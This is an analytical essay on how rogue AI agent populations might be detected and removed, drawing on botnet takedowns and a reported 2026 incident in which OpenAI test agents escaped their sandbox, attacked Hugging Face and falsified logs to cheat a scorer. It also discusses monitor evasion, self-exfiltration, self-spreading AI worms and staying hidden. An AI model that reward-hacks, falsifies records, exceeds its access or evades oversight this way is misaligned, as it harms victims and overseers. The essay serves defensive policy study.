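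Sekoia built a website where national authorities could order the cleaning of networks in their own countries, because it did not think it should delete software from strangers' computers worldwide. Authorities in 34 countries asked for data on infections, 22 expressed interest in cleaning and ten went ahead, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The campaign sent 59,475 commands to 5,539 addresses under the supervision of Paris prosecutors. SC Magazine's *Joint France Europol operation seeks to purge PlugX malware infections* lists France, Portugal, Slovakia, Austria, Croatia and Malta among the first countries to take part.

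In January 2025, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted the PlugX malware from about 4,258 US computers and networks. The FBI had obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, the last of which expired on 3 January. A reader commenting on Schneier's *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (2025) contrasted the number of deletions with the 45,000 US IP addresses linked to the malware. The real gap was probably smaller, because one computer can use several addresses over time.

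The FBI's total and the French-led campaign's add up to fewer than 10,000, even if they do not overlap. That is about a tenth of the number of addresses that contacted Sekoia on an ordinary day. The comparison is rough because several computers can share an address, but most of the botnet probably never received the command.

Germany was one of the countries that held back. The BKA told heise that it lacked the necessary powers, although it had taken a bolder step against Emotet. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, instead sent notices through internet providers, which heise says leads to very low cleanup rates. The BSI described the number of people affected in Germany by January 2025 as very low.

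#### Gootloader

The Gootloader round of Operation Endgame, in November 2026, removed malware from even fewer machines. US authorities cleaned about 100 servers under court warrants, including WordPress sites, which mattered more than an ordinary victim's computer because they spread the malware. The thousands of infected computers were mostly handled separately. The US Department of Justice says Shadowserver worked with internet providers and national response teams to identify them and help notify the victims. After eight years of Gootloader, cleaning a victim's computer still depended largely on someone acting on a notification.

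### Which obstacles yield to money or law

Notification is cheap and easy to expand. By late 2016, German authorities had sent providers more than 4.5 million notices about infected systems in under three years, according to the prosecutor's office in Verden (Staatsanwaltschaft Verden, 2016). But more notices won't achieve much if emails make as little difference as they did in the Mirai trial. Quarantine works better, and a government could pay for it or require it.

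Legal authority can change too. In November 2026, less than two years after the BKA said it could not act against PlugX, both chambers of the German parliament approved new powers to repel cyberattacks, as dpa-AFX's *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026) reports. The bill as it came before the Bundestag let federal police redirect internet traffic and delete or alter data on other people's systems. So at least one refusal came from a gap in a friendly government's law rather than from a structural limit.

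Such changes matter because these operations were limited more by how many devices defenders could reach than by how well the cleaning worked. In the earlier formula for the share that survives, *S* = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *d*, *f* can stand for the share of infected devices that defenders cannot find or lawfully act on. If *f* is 0.9, roughly as with PlugX, and *d* is 0.08, as with quarantine, about 91 per cent of the infections remain. A perfect cleaning method (*d* = 0) would still leave 90 per cent, whereas lowering *f* to 0.5 with the original method would leave 54 per cent.

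Foreign jurisdiction keeps *f* above zero however much one government spends, because a judge in Pennsylvania cannot authorise deletions in Russia. Unlike arresting a suspect in a haven, though, removing malware like PlugX could be done remotely, so the barrier was legal and not physical. Sekoia's reply would have worked on any computer that contacted its server, in any country, and a sufficiently alarmed government might have sent it to all of them and dealt with the diplomatic complaints afterwards.

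This shortcut works only when malware runs commands from whoever controls its server, as Emotet and PlugX did. A rogue AI agent might have no such server, or might check where its instructions came from. Defenders would then need another way into each machine, such as help from the company that owns it.

Reinfection is harder to solve with a warrant. The PlugX command cleaned a computer but left the worm on any infected USB drive, which could reinfect the computer when somebody plugged it in again. The campaign sent almost 11 commands per address, so either many addresses had several infected computers behind them or the same computers kept getting reinfected. Sekoia had a more thorough method that also cleaned USB drives, but only those plugged in at the time. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way PlugX spread made it "nearly unstoppable". SecurityWeek pointed out that neither command would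 reach computers that never connect to the internet.

Some devices also have flaws that nobody can patch, like the old routers that Volt Typhoon hijacked. Someone could pay to replace them, but would have to find them first. Çetin and colleagues could identify the type of device for only 36 per cent of the infected customers, and the provider could not tell customers in its notice which of their devices to fix. An offer of free replacements would therefore still depend on owners working out what to replace. Routers that belong to the internet provider should be easier to deal with, because the provider knows where they are and can update or swap them itself. Noroozian notes that many of the exploited devices are routers of this kind.

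Deleting software remotely can also break a victim's machine. The FBI tested the PlugX command beforehand and found that it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions. The campaign mostly avoided Sekoia's more thorough method, which rearranged folders and deleted files on USB drives. The think tank interface warned in a comment on the German bill that this kind of operation could cause unintended damage.

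Careful testing lowers the risk but cannot cover every combination of hardware and software. Suppose a command breaks one machine in 10,000. Used on 4,258 computers, it would have about a 65 per cent chance of breaking none of them. Used on a million, it would break about 100, and some of those might be in hospitals. A government could decide that removing a dangerous population was worth that much damage, but nobody had to make that choice in these operations.

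## Whether a rogue AI population would be recognised and given priority

A government would risk breaking hospital computers only if it believed it was dealing with something dangerous. Before a rogue AI population could draw that kind of effort, somebody would have to notice it, work out that no human was in control of it, and persuade people with money and legal powers to act. The chance of removing the population is therefore a product:

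P(removal) = P(recognition) × P(priority, given recognition) × P(success, given priority)

The dispute about botnets is mostly about the last factor. If the three factors were, for illustration, 80, 60 and 50 per cent, the chance of removal would be 24 per cent. A method of removal that never failed would raise it only to 48 per cent.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

The best evidence about recognition comes from the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows how long a company with unusually good access to its agents took to understand what they were doing. It is not evidence about whether defenders could eradicate a population at large, because OpenAI was running these agents and could shut them down once it decided to. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published in August.

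| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or decided | Days before recognition |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 55 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 23 |
| 5 July | The agents' activity has crashed an internal service; staff find that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down | 15 |
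| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | 13 |
| 8 July | Agents in the new tests start to reach the internet | 12 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | 9 to 7 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses that somebody has attacked it | 4 |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | 3 |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face | 1 |
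| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible | 0 |

Staff noticed the agents misbehaving early on but did not realise how much it mattered. On 27 June the responders correctly traced the suspicious activity to agents in a cybersecurity test and found the message board, but they let the test continue. In early July, after the crash, the leaders in charge of handling incidents did not know about the message board or did not grasp its significance, although people elsewhere in the company had first seen it nearly six weeks earlier.

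There was a lot of activity to notice. OpenAI asked two AI risk research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They counted 70,000 messages and 1,200 agents that had used the message board (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

Each company knew only part of what had happened. Hugging Face knew that an intruder had stolen some of its credentials, and OpenAI knew that its agents had been breaking rules. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If the agents had belonged to nobody, Hugging Face would have had no owner to exchange information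 with.

The delay may also have made the agents more dangerous. The model that did most of the damage was in training while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. In July, after OpenAI had blocked the old board, that model's agents built a new one. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

#### What a delay would cost

OpenAI's agents were not copying themselves, but a rogue AI population would be, so a late response would leave more copies to remove. If the number of copies doubles every *T* days, a delay of *D* days multiplies it by 2^(*D*/*T*). Suppose that a population starts with 100 copies and doubles every week, and that defenders then have a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing each copy, as in the earlier sweep example.

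| Delay | Copies when the sweep begins | Chance of removing every copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90% |
| 12 days (from 8 July) | 328 | 72% |
| 23 days (from 27 June) | 975 | 38% |
| 55 days (from about 26 May) | About 23,000 | About 1 in 12 billion |

The weekly doubling is invented, and real growth would slow as the agents ran short of work or machines. But a delay like OpenAI's could plausibly let a population that defenders could have eradicated grow until they could only contain it, and more staff and money would not fully make up for the lost time.

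#### Whether the delay was a matter of priority

OpenAI already had better monitoring than it was using. It later ran the review system from its public products on records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company now says it will alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves it. If that works, it would cut the delay from weeks to hours at most. Slow recognition inside an AI company therefore looks fixable with effort.

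A rogue AI population would probably be harder to recognise outside a company. METR and Redwood Research could read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. Nobody would have a complete record of agents running on rented and hijacked machines in many countries. Cloud providers, banks, victims and the companies that sell access to models would each see only part of the activity. The agents in the OpenAI tests also put a lot of effort into falsifying the logs of their own actions, and investigators depend on the same kind of logs. The agents did this to get an automated scorer to accept answers they had obtained by cheating, and as far as anyone knows they had no interest in hiding from the police.

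Another rogue AI population would be easier to recognise in some ways. OpenAI described the incident as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking somebody without authorisation, so its staff had no earlier example to compare it with, but the next people to see something similar will. Agents that attack companies also draw attention to themselves, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days after it happened. Agents that operate quietly and pay for their servers would not give anyone a comparable reason to look.

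### Telling rogue agents from criminals' agents

Even if victims notice an attack by AI agents, they may assume that a person is behind it, and they will usually be right. OpenAI expects criminals to adopt groups of attacking agents like the ones in its own tests. If they do, a rogue population will account for only a small share of attacks by AI agents.

Suppose that in one month investigators learn of 10,000 break-ins by AI agents, ten of which were carried out by a rogue population. They look for a sign of rogue activity, such as stolen money that pays for servers and never reaches a person. If the sign appears in 90 per cent of the rogue cases and 5 per cent of the cases run by criminals, they will find it in nine rogue cases and about 500 criminal ones. A case with the sign therefore has less than a 2 per cent chance of being rogue, and a detective with a normal workload would sensibly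 treat it as ordinary crime.

If a case shows a second sign, equally reliable and independent of the first, the chance that it is rogue rises to about 24 per cent. With a third such sign, it rises to about 85 per cent. But somebody has to put the signs together, and different parties may hold them. A bank might have the payment records, a cloud provider the server logs and a victim the stolen files. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide for themselves how, when and what to report after an AI breaks out of its test environment, though governments are demanding change.

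The distinction itself could also be blurred. A criminal might release agents to steal money and then lose control of them, much as the makers of PlugX lost control of their worm. Victims would see no difference when this happened. Legitimate businesses might also let their agents rent servers and start new copies when there is more work, and an agent whose owner isn't paying attention looks a lot like one with no owner.

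Mistaking rogue AI agents for agents run by criminals would not necessarily be disastrous, because much of the response would be the same. Police would still seize servers, and companies would still fix their security. But the police would be looking for an operator to arrest, and might close the case once they had arrested somebody. They would also give the case the same priority as other cybercrime, which is low, judging by the evidence from Britain and the United States.

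### When an incident becomes an emergency

A year before the Hugging Face incident, the research organisation RAND warned that governments and companies were not ready for such an incident. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) looked at situations where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with possibly catastrophic results. It found that governments and others had no common framework for analysing such cases. People did not agree on which abilities would let an AI escape control or which warning signs were best.

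Detection depended mainly on the developers, who tested models before release and monitored them afterwards, with little checking by outsiders. Somani and colleagues noted that a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Open-source models are even harder to monitor, because people can modify and run them with limited oversight. A rogue population running on such a model might have no developer watching it.

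The finding most relevant to the events of 2026 is that companies' safety frameworks handled escalation inconsistently, and there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, the decision falls to whoever is on duty, as it did to the on-call staff at OpenAI on 27 June.

A simple rule shows what such a person is up against. Stopping is worthwhile if

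*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the activity is the start of something serious, *L* is the loss if it is, and *C* is the cost of stopping. If a pause costs $100,000 and a serious incident costs $50 million, it makes sense to stop whenever *p* is above 0.2 per cent. Few people can tell a probability of 0.2 per cent from one of 0.02 per cent, which is a good reason to fix the threshold in advance. The loss may also fall on somebody else. OpenAI would have borne the cost of stopping its tests, but Hugging Face bore much of the cost of continuing them. This is the same mismatch of incentives that leaves infected routers uncleaned.

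A rule with a low threshold, such as stopping work at a one-in-500 chance, will produce many false alarms, and responders who have dealt with 300 of them may start to ignore the rule. Somani and colleagues recommended that developers write down clear escalation procedures and test them in regular exercises. They also wanted governments to agree on a definition and criteria for detection, consider mandatory reporting, and protect employees who report problems.

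Even a good definition might exclude some rogue populations. If "loss of control" requires the possibility of a catastrophe, officials could spend the months when removal is easiest arguing about whether a few thousand agents that sell translations and pay for their servers qualify. Somani and colleagues also warned that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

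### Who would be in charge

If somebody did declare an emergency, it is not obvious who would lead the response. In the United States, the FBI has deleted malware from private machines under warrant, and military hackers can operate abroad. The model's developer, if there is one, knows best how its agents behave, and cloud companies can find and switch off the machines the agents run on. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, probably understands the threat better than most police forces, but its job is research and it has no obvious means of pursuing agents across borders.

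Each of these would be a reasonable part of a response. But responding to a population spread over many countries would require most of them at once, within days, and they have different legal powers and different habits about sharing information. In the American ransomware effort, even federal prosecutors did not always share information with each other.

American agencies have begun to write voluntary guidance on rogue AI agents. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the standards agency NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents involving such agents. These should help organisations that find rogue agents on their own networks. But a rogue population would be spread across thousands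 of networks, including those of people who have never heard of NIST, and guidance to individual organisations does not make anyone responsible for removing the whole population.

Drills would be a cheap way to find the gaps. A government could release harmless test agents on dedicated machines and see how long the agencies took to identify and remove them. Both sides of the debate currently have to guess this response time.

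### What governments did after July 2026

In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI asking for more details about the incident, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, CyberScoop reported. A US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI on 30 September. Its members asked how rogue agents would contribute to future cyberattacks and how the law could hold developers liable, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

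In September, AI chief executives signed an accord with the White House on what President Trump calls "super intelligence". He described the accord as "morally binding". On 4 October he announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

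The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders had warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". Emil Michael, a senior defence official, was to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches and similar problems. The president's science advisers were to write a report on AI risk, whose subjects would include "model control and accountability". The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

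The White House preferred to rely on lawsuits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubted whether existing US law covered rogue agents, and that members of Congress were drafting bills.

This response was quicker than the response to botnets and involved more senior officials. Less than three months after OpenAI admitted responsibility, the head of American intelligence was chairing a task force, even though, according to OpenAI, the agents had affected none of its customers' data and the main victim was a single company. This is evidence against the view that governments would ignore a rogue AI population as they ignore infected cameras.

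However, nearly all of these measures concern what AI companies should report and who should pay for the damage. They suit an incident like OpenAI's, where a known company ran the agents. A population running on an open-weight model might have no company to file the report and nobody to sue. An AI company's early warning would help if agents had just escaped from it, and could be most valuable then because the population would still be small. But reporting does not remove agents, and none of these measures clearly gave an agency the staff or legal powers to hunt for them on other people's machines.

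It is also early to judge. Governments were responding to agents that OpenAI had already shut down, and an active population might have produced a much stronger reaction. But the government campaign against ransomware after the Colonial Pipeline attack shows that even a high official priority may change little.

### Reasons the response might stay weak

In the 2024 forum debate about self-copying agents, one participant saw about a 60 per cent chance that humanity would respond very cautiously, by hunting down and shutting off all autonomous AIs. The participant did not think the arguments justified a figure above about 70 per cent. Both numbers are one person's judgement, made two years before the Hugging Face incident.

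The first was legal. This participant knew of no law anywhere that forbids an autonomous AI from existing if it obeys other laws. Police who found one would have to identify a crime before they could act. That would be easy if the agents had broken into somebody's server, but an agent might instead open an account under a false name, do freelance work and pay its bills. Using a false name may breach the provider's terms or even the law, but it is unlikely to lead to an international operation.

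A complete response to a rogue AI population would also need either the co-operation of dozens of countries or hacking operations on foreign soil. Governments have done such things before, for example against Iran's nuclear programme, because they thought a nuclear-armed Iran would be very dangerous. It is not clear that they would ever see autonomous AIs as a comparable danger.

The public might also tolerate rogue AIs. People keep using the products of technology companies whose owners they say they despise, and they might be just as willing to buy services from an AI with no owner. If autonomous AIs behaved like small businesses and caused no visible harm, sceptics could say that the warnings had been theoretical and had proved wrong. An official who wanted an expensive purge would first have to win that argument.

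Events since then have weakened some of these doubts. In 2024, self-copying AI was a strange subject to raise with a politician, but by autumn 2026 senators were holding a hearing on rogue AI. They were reacting to a break-in with an identifiable victim, however, so the hearing is evidence about how governments treat agents that attack companies, and we can infer little from it about how they would treat agents that don't attack anyone.

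#### People who would lose money from a purge

Cloud providers would profit from a rogue AI population that rented their hardware, which would give them a reason not to investigate it. If each copy rents hardware for a dollar an hour, 10,000 copies spend about $88 million a year. Spread over 100 providers, that is nearly $900,000 each, from customers who pay on time and need no support. A provider that investigated its suspicions could lose that revenue. The owner of a hijacked server would want the agents removed, so agents that pay for hardware might last longer than agents that steal it.

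Customers could also resist efforts to remove rogue agents. A business that gets cheap and reliable work from an agent may not want to know who runs it. Many measures that would hamper rogue agents, such as identity checks on everyone who rents powerful processors or limits on publishing models, would also inconvenience legitimate users and developers. Those users and developers would object, and their case would be stronger if nobody could point to serious harm.

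The incentives matter mainly while the population is still small and a modest effort might remove it. Once the agents had done something terrible, such as shutting down a hospital, cloud providers would not defend them as customers.

#### Quiet populations and loud ones

The chances of recognition, priority and success therefore depend on how the agents behave. In an invented example, one population attacks companies and has a 95 per cent chance of being recognised and a 90 per cent chance of then becoming a priority. A second population earns its money quietly, and its chances are 40 and 25 per cent. If an all-out effort succeeds half the time against either population, defenders have about a 43 per cent chance of removing the first and a 5 per cent chance of removing the second.

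If several rogue AI populations appear and defenders go after the conspicuous ones, those left after a few years will mostly be quiet, even if no agent planned it. The same thing may have happened with botnets, though a botnet operator can read the news and decide to be more careful, while agents would need similar foresight or luck to stay quiet.

### Negotiating instead of hunting

After the Hugging Face incident, an online proposal argued that governments should not try to hunt down every copy of a rogue AI, even if they recognised the threat. In its scenario, a group of agents has copied its model out of an AI company and installed itself in hacked data centres. Deleting every copy would be difficult and might require hacking operations in several countries, but the proposal's main argument is that the agents may not be enemies. They might only want more computing power to help the copies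 still in the company score well on their tasks, which is what the company trained them to do. According to the proposal, treating them as enemies would set a terrible precedent and could make later conflicts with AIs worse.

Under this proposal, humans would contact the agents and ask for a representative. If the agents were chasing high scores, humans would reassure them and accept some of the blame for setting impossible tasks. They would also explain that the agents had committed crimes and that people were frightened. Then they would ask the agents to return voluntarily and guarantee that nobody would delete them. The offer might include a few more tasks with full marks, or some computing power to use as they liked.

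The evidence from July gives this some support. METR and Redwood Research concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Forlini reported that OpenAI found its models behaved worst when they had a great deal of time to spend on a task that might be impossible. One agent often assigned work to others, so there might be an agent that people could talk to. The agents caused real damage, but nothing suggests that they were at war with humanity.

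The most direct objection is that the offer rewards escape. An agent with an impossible task gets nothing by working honestly. If escaped agents receive full marks, any chance of a deal makes escape the better choice, at least for an agent that knows about the policy and cares about its score. Worse, if frightening people wins concessions, agents might look for ways to threaten humans that they would otherwise have had no use for. They could also attempt something more ambitious first and accept the deal only if it failed.

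Supporters reply that refusing to negotiate also has downsides, and that people usually gain more from trade than they lose to extortion. They add that the agents in the July incident were not very ruthless and held back from some mild forms of deception. That description is fair, but it is a weak basis for a general policy, because later agents may behave differently if they learn about the policy. A narrower offer would avoid part of the problem. For instance, humans could promise not to delete agents that surrender, without promising them full marks.

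The proposal also assumes a particular kind of rogue AI. Criminals might remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, use it for large-scale attacks and then lose control of it. Such agents would have no company to return to, and nobody knows what goals they would pursue.

Even friendly negotiations could leave some copies at large, because a representative might speak for most copies without being able to bind all of them. If 10,000 copies receive the offer and 99.9 per cent accept, about ten remain, as many as after the sweep with a miss rate of one in a thousand. Those ten would be the copies least willing to co-operate. Humans would also have no good way to check that a group of agents had handed over every copy. Negotiation could shrink a population with little effort, and the agents that surrendered might help to find the rest, but somebody would probably still have to track down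 the remaining copies.

Talks also take time, and a population that doubles every week would be 16 times as large after four weeks. Defenders could limit this growth by cutting off the agents' money and computing power during the talks, but the agents might regard that as an attack, which is what the proposal was meant to avoid.

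## What defenders could do against rogue AI at full effort, and at what cost

A government that recognised a rogue AI population and decided not to negotiate with it would still have to find an effective response. It could start with the methods that worked against botnets, but a rogue AI population would have resource needs and capabilities that botnets don't.

### Amodei's warning and the replies

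The best-known comparison with botnets comes from Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, quoted in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026). Amodei warned that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails. The essay argued for slowing AI development and, as Sabin pointed out, gave few specifics about how a takeover would happen.

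Critics mostly attacked the scale of the prediction. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be expensive and nearly impossible, because the internet is made up of many separate networks and technologies. Other specialists thought agents could do great harm without taking over the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Agents may already have started doing something like this, since Franzen reports that researchers linked OpenAI's agents to hundreds of malicious packages on RubyGems, a public library of software components.

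For removal, "persistent" matters much more than "entire" in Amodei's warning. A population on one machine in a million would be far from a takeover, but it could still be impossible to eradicate.

Rob T. Lee describes the agents' need for either a commercial model or computing power that they pay for as a "leash". John Thickstun told Ortutay that very little of the world's computing infrastructure can host the most capable models. If both are right, defenders would have far fewer places to search than they do with a botnet, which can run on cheap cameras.

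### A worm that brings its own model

Lee's argument assumes that agents with an open-weight model pay for their computing power rather than steal it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested whether a worm could run on stolen computing power in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, built a worm around an open-weight model small enough to fit on a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller devices. Five of the machines represented computers with GPUs. The worm is designed to install its model on any GPU machine it captures, so that infected machines too weak to run the model can send their questions there.

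Guan and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, with nobody guiding the worm. On average it gained administrator access to 23.1 of the 33 machines and got copies of itself running on 20.4. Only 44 per cent of attempts to exploit a machine succeeded, but other copies kept retrying the difficult targets. The worm could also use security advisories published after its model's training. On three machines with recently disclosed flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

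A company that sells access to models could do nothing about such a worm. As The Hacker News (2026) put it, "There is no API key to revoke." (An API key is the password that a program uses to reach a commercial model.)

However, the main runs did not test the whole cycle. The researchers had only 30 GPUs, so every copy of the worm drew on a shared pool that they supplied. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The network was also an easy target. Every machine had at least one planted weakness and could be reached from every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Even so, the worm took about five days to reach half of the machines, whereas WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers within days. The study is good evidence that such a worm can spread, but nobody tried to remove the worm during the runs,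 so it provides almost no evidence about whether one would survive a takedown.

Defenders could also exploit the design's dependence on GPU machines. These play much the same part as a botnet's command servers, because infected machines that cannot reach a model are close to inert. If defenders have a 10 per cent chance of missing each machine, they have about a 3 per cent chance of cleaning all 33, but a 59 per cent chance of cleaning all five with GPUs. The Hacker News recommends separating GPU machines from the rest of a company's network and watching for AI models running where nobody installed one. The remaining copies would still be a hazard, since they could start work again if they found another model to use.

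Thickstun's argument still holds after the Toronto study, but only for agents running the most capable models. The worm's model ran on types of GPU that have shipped in the millions. Defenders could therefore search a modest number of data centres for very capable agents, but would have to look in many more places for weaker ones. Their advantage against very capable agents will shrink as small models improve. Guan and colleagues think earlier evaluations underrated small models, because the software around a model can supply much of the technical knowledge it lacks.

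### No operator to arrest

Agents with money could rent computing power instead of stealing it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies, told Ortutay that an AI could arrange to run on a cloud company's hardware, where its developer could no longer turn it off. The people paying for the machines might not know it was there. *AI Replication* (Rohlf, 2024) describes how an agent might earn money by doing freelance writing or programming, or by collecting the rewards, sometimes tens of thousands of dollars, that companies offer for reporting security flaws. It could keep the money in cryptocurrency, so it would not need a bank.

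Such an agent would also need someone willing to rent or sell it processors without checking who it was. Hjalmar Wijk expected agents to find data-centre operators who ask few questions, which seems plausible, but nobody has tested how far an agent would get. Governments could change the current rules and habits that lead to lax checks.

Even at full effort, governments would have no one to arrest. Botnet takedowns have tended to last longer when police caught the operators or seized their equipment. Rohlf, who is generally sceptical of AI doom, argues that the threat of arrest would not deter an AI agent: "There is no cost you can extract from a large vector of numbers."

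Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, is more hopeful about a different kind of deterrence, in which an AI considering a takeover might hold back if it expected humans to be able to stop it. This could work on an agent that plans carefully and would rather stay hidden than fail. It would not deter agents that only want to keep running, because they aren't planning a takeover.

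Agents could also adapt while defenders were attacking them. The Hacker News reports that the Toronto worm rewrote its own code several times to get around security controls on the test machines, although the researchers had not programmed it to do so. Unlike Sality's network, which never changed, agents like these might adapt between the rehearsal and the operation, so a method that worked in rehearsal could fail.

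A rogue AI population looks easier to contain than a botnet but harder to eradicate. Its need for models and processors limits how large it can grow, which helps defenders contain it. That need helps much less with eradication, because a remnant of ten copies might need only ten processors out of millions.

### Cutting off the models

Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University, sorts the possible responses into three classes. The mildest affect at most a single data centre. More severe ones restrict parts of the infrastructure that an AI depends on, such as networks and groups of data centres. The most severe shut down critical infrastructure, including electricity, over wide areas.

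Switching off hosted models would usually belong to the mildest class. If rogue agents rely on a commercial model, its provider can close their accounts. If they are still running on their developer's machines, the developer can stop them there. Axios reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product that can stop a single agent or a customer's entire account by blocking the credentials the agents need.

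These measures depend on identifying the rogue agents. For a report on one of its earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its monitoring system ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The system missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. Anthropic had designed the attacks for the test, so ordinary rogue agents might be easier to spot. But even a much better monitor would miss some agents, which would stay connected and keep operating.

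Rogue agents could also change models. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, has seen hackers switch to open-source models after running into Claude's safeguards, according to Sabin. The switch might still leave the agents worse off. If the replacement were less capable, they would earn less and make more mistakes, and they would have to find hardware of their own.

The side effects would be moderate. A provider that closed suspicious accounts would cut off some honest customers, and a hospital or a bank might depend on one of those customers. Switching off a popular model for everyone would disrupt far more businesses, but the provider could switch it on again in an afternoon.

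### Controlling the processors

A government could target the hardware instead. It could track where chips go after sale, require companies that rent out powerful processors to verify their customers, and order data centres to disconnect machines that run rogue agents.

A more ambitious version would build the control into the chip. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed processors that work only with a valid authorisation, which Axios describes as a kind of operating licence. If defenders withheld the licence, the chip and any agent running on it would stop. Defenders would need to identify only the chips without an approved user, not each agent. Versions of this technology exist, but the think tank said they needed strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and that countries with access to the chips would have to co-ordinate.

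It would also come too late for an emergency that began tomorrow, because it wouldn't affect chips that people already own. If a fifth of the remaining chips wore out each year, about a third would still be working after five years. Ordinary GPUs like the ones in the Toronto study could run small models throughout that time.

Identity checks on rented processors could start much sooner. Agents that could no longer rent would have to steal computing power or shut down, and owners are more likely to look for theft than to investigate paying customers. The checks could therefore make quiet agents easier to notice, even if they didn't remove any directly.

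Controls on processors would not affect agents that had already spread to consumer devices or to data centres in an unhelpful country. Gruetzemacher points out that measures in the middle class assume the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can identify and control. Such measures would probably work best in what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", the short period after an AI escapes when it still depends on identifiable machines and has no backups elsewhere. Slow recognition, like OpenAI's in July, could use up the whole window.

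Identity checks and chip licensing would burden everyone who uses powerful chips. Identity checks are a nuisance, but banks and their customers already tolerate them. Licensing is a bigger worry because a fault in the system could stop computers in many countries at once, and the government that issued the licences would have power over other countries' industries. Other governments might refuse to buy the chips for that reason.

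### Sending software to hunt software

If a dangerous AI population had already spread around the world, a government might consider measures that nobody would use against a botnet. Vermeer (2025) examined three of them for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*. Vermeer assumes the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat, and considers only options that might have global reach and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice.

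The least destructive option is specialised AI, which could take two forms. One, a "hunter/killer", would break into machines where the rogue AI had spread and delete it. The other, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up their computing power on pointless calculations, leaving less for the rogue AI.

A hunter/killer would need to be good at breaking into computers, able to beat an opponent that adapts, and still under human control. Vermeer doubts that the last two are compatible, because the restrictions that keep the hunter safe might also make it lose. The hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, though, since it could use entire data centres while the rogue AI might have to rely on many hijacked devices. Someone who accepts Lee's argument about the leash should find this option fairly promising, because the leash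 would constrain only the rogue AI.

This is the only one of the three options designed to remove the rogue AI from infected machines and leave them working. It is also the most speculative, because nobody has built such a system. It could not reach a copy on a computer that was switched off or disconnected. Gruetzemacher thinks it would be more useful for cleaning up after other measures had stopped the AI from spreading, since it would not immediately cut the AI off from anything it needs.

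A hunter/killer would also have to enter computers without their owners' permission, as the FBI did with PlugX, but in far greater numbers. If it entered a billion machines and broke one in 10,000, it would break 100,000. Digital vermin would do more damage, because they work by slowing down other people's computers. Vermeer suggests giving them a kill switch for use after the crisis but treats it as optional because the rogue AI might exploit it, so a government could end up with a second population that it couldn't remove.

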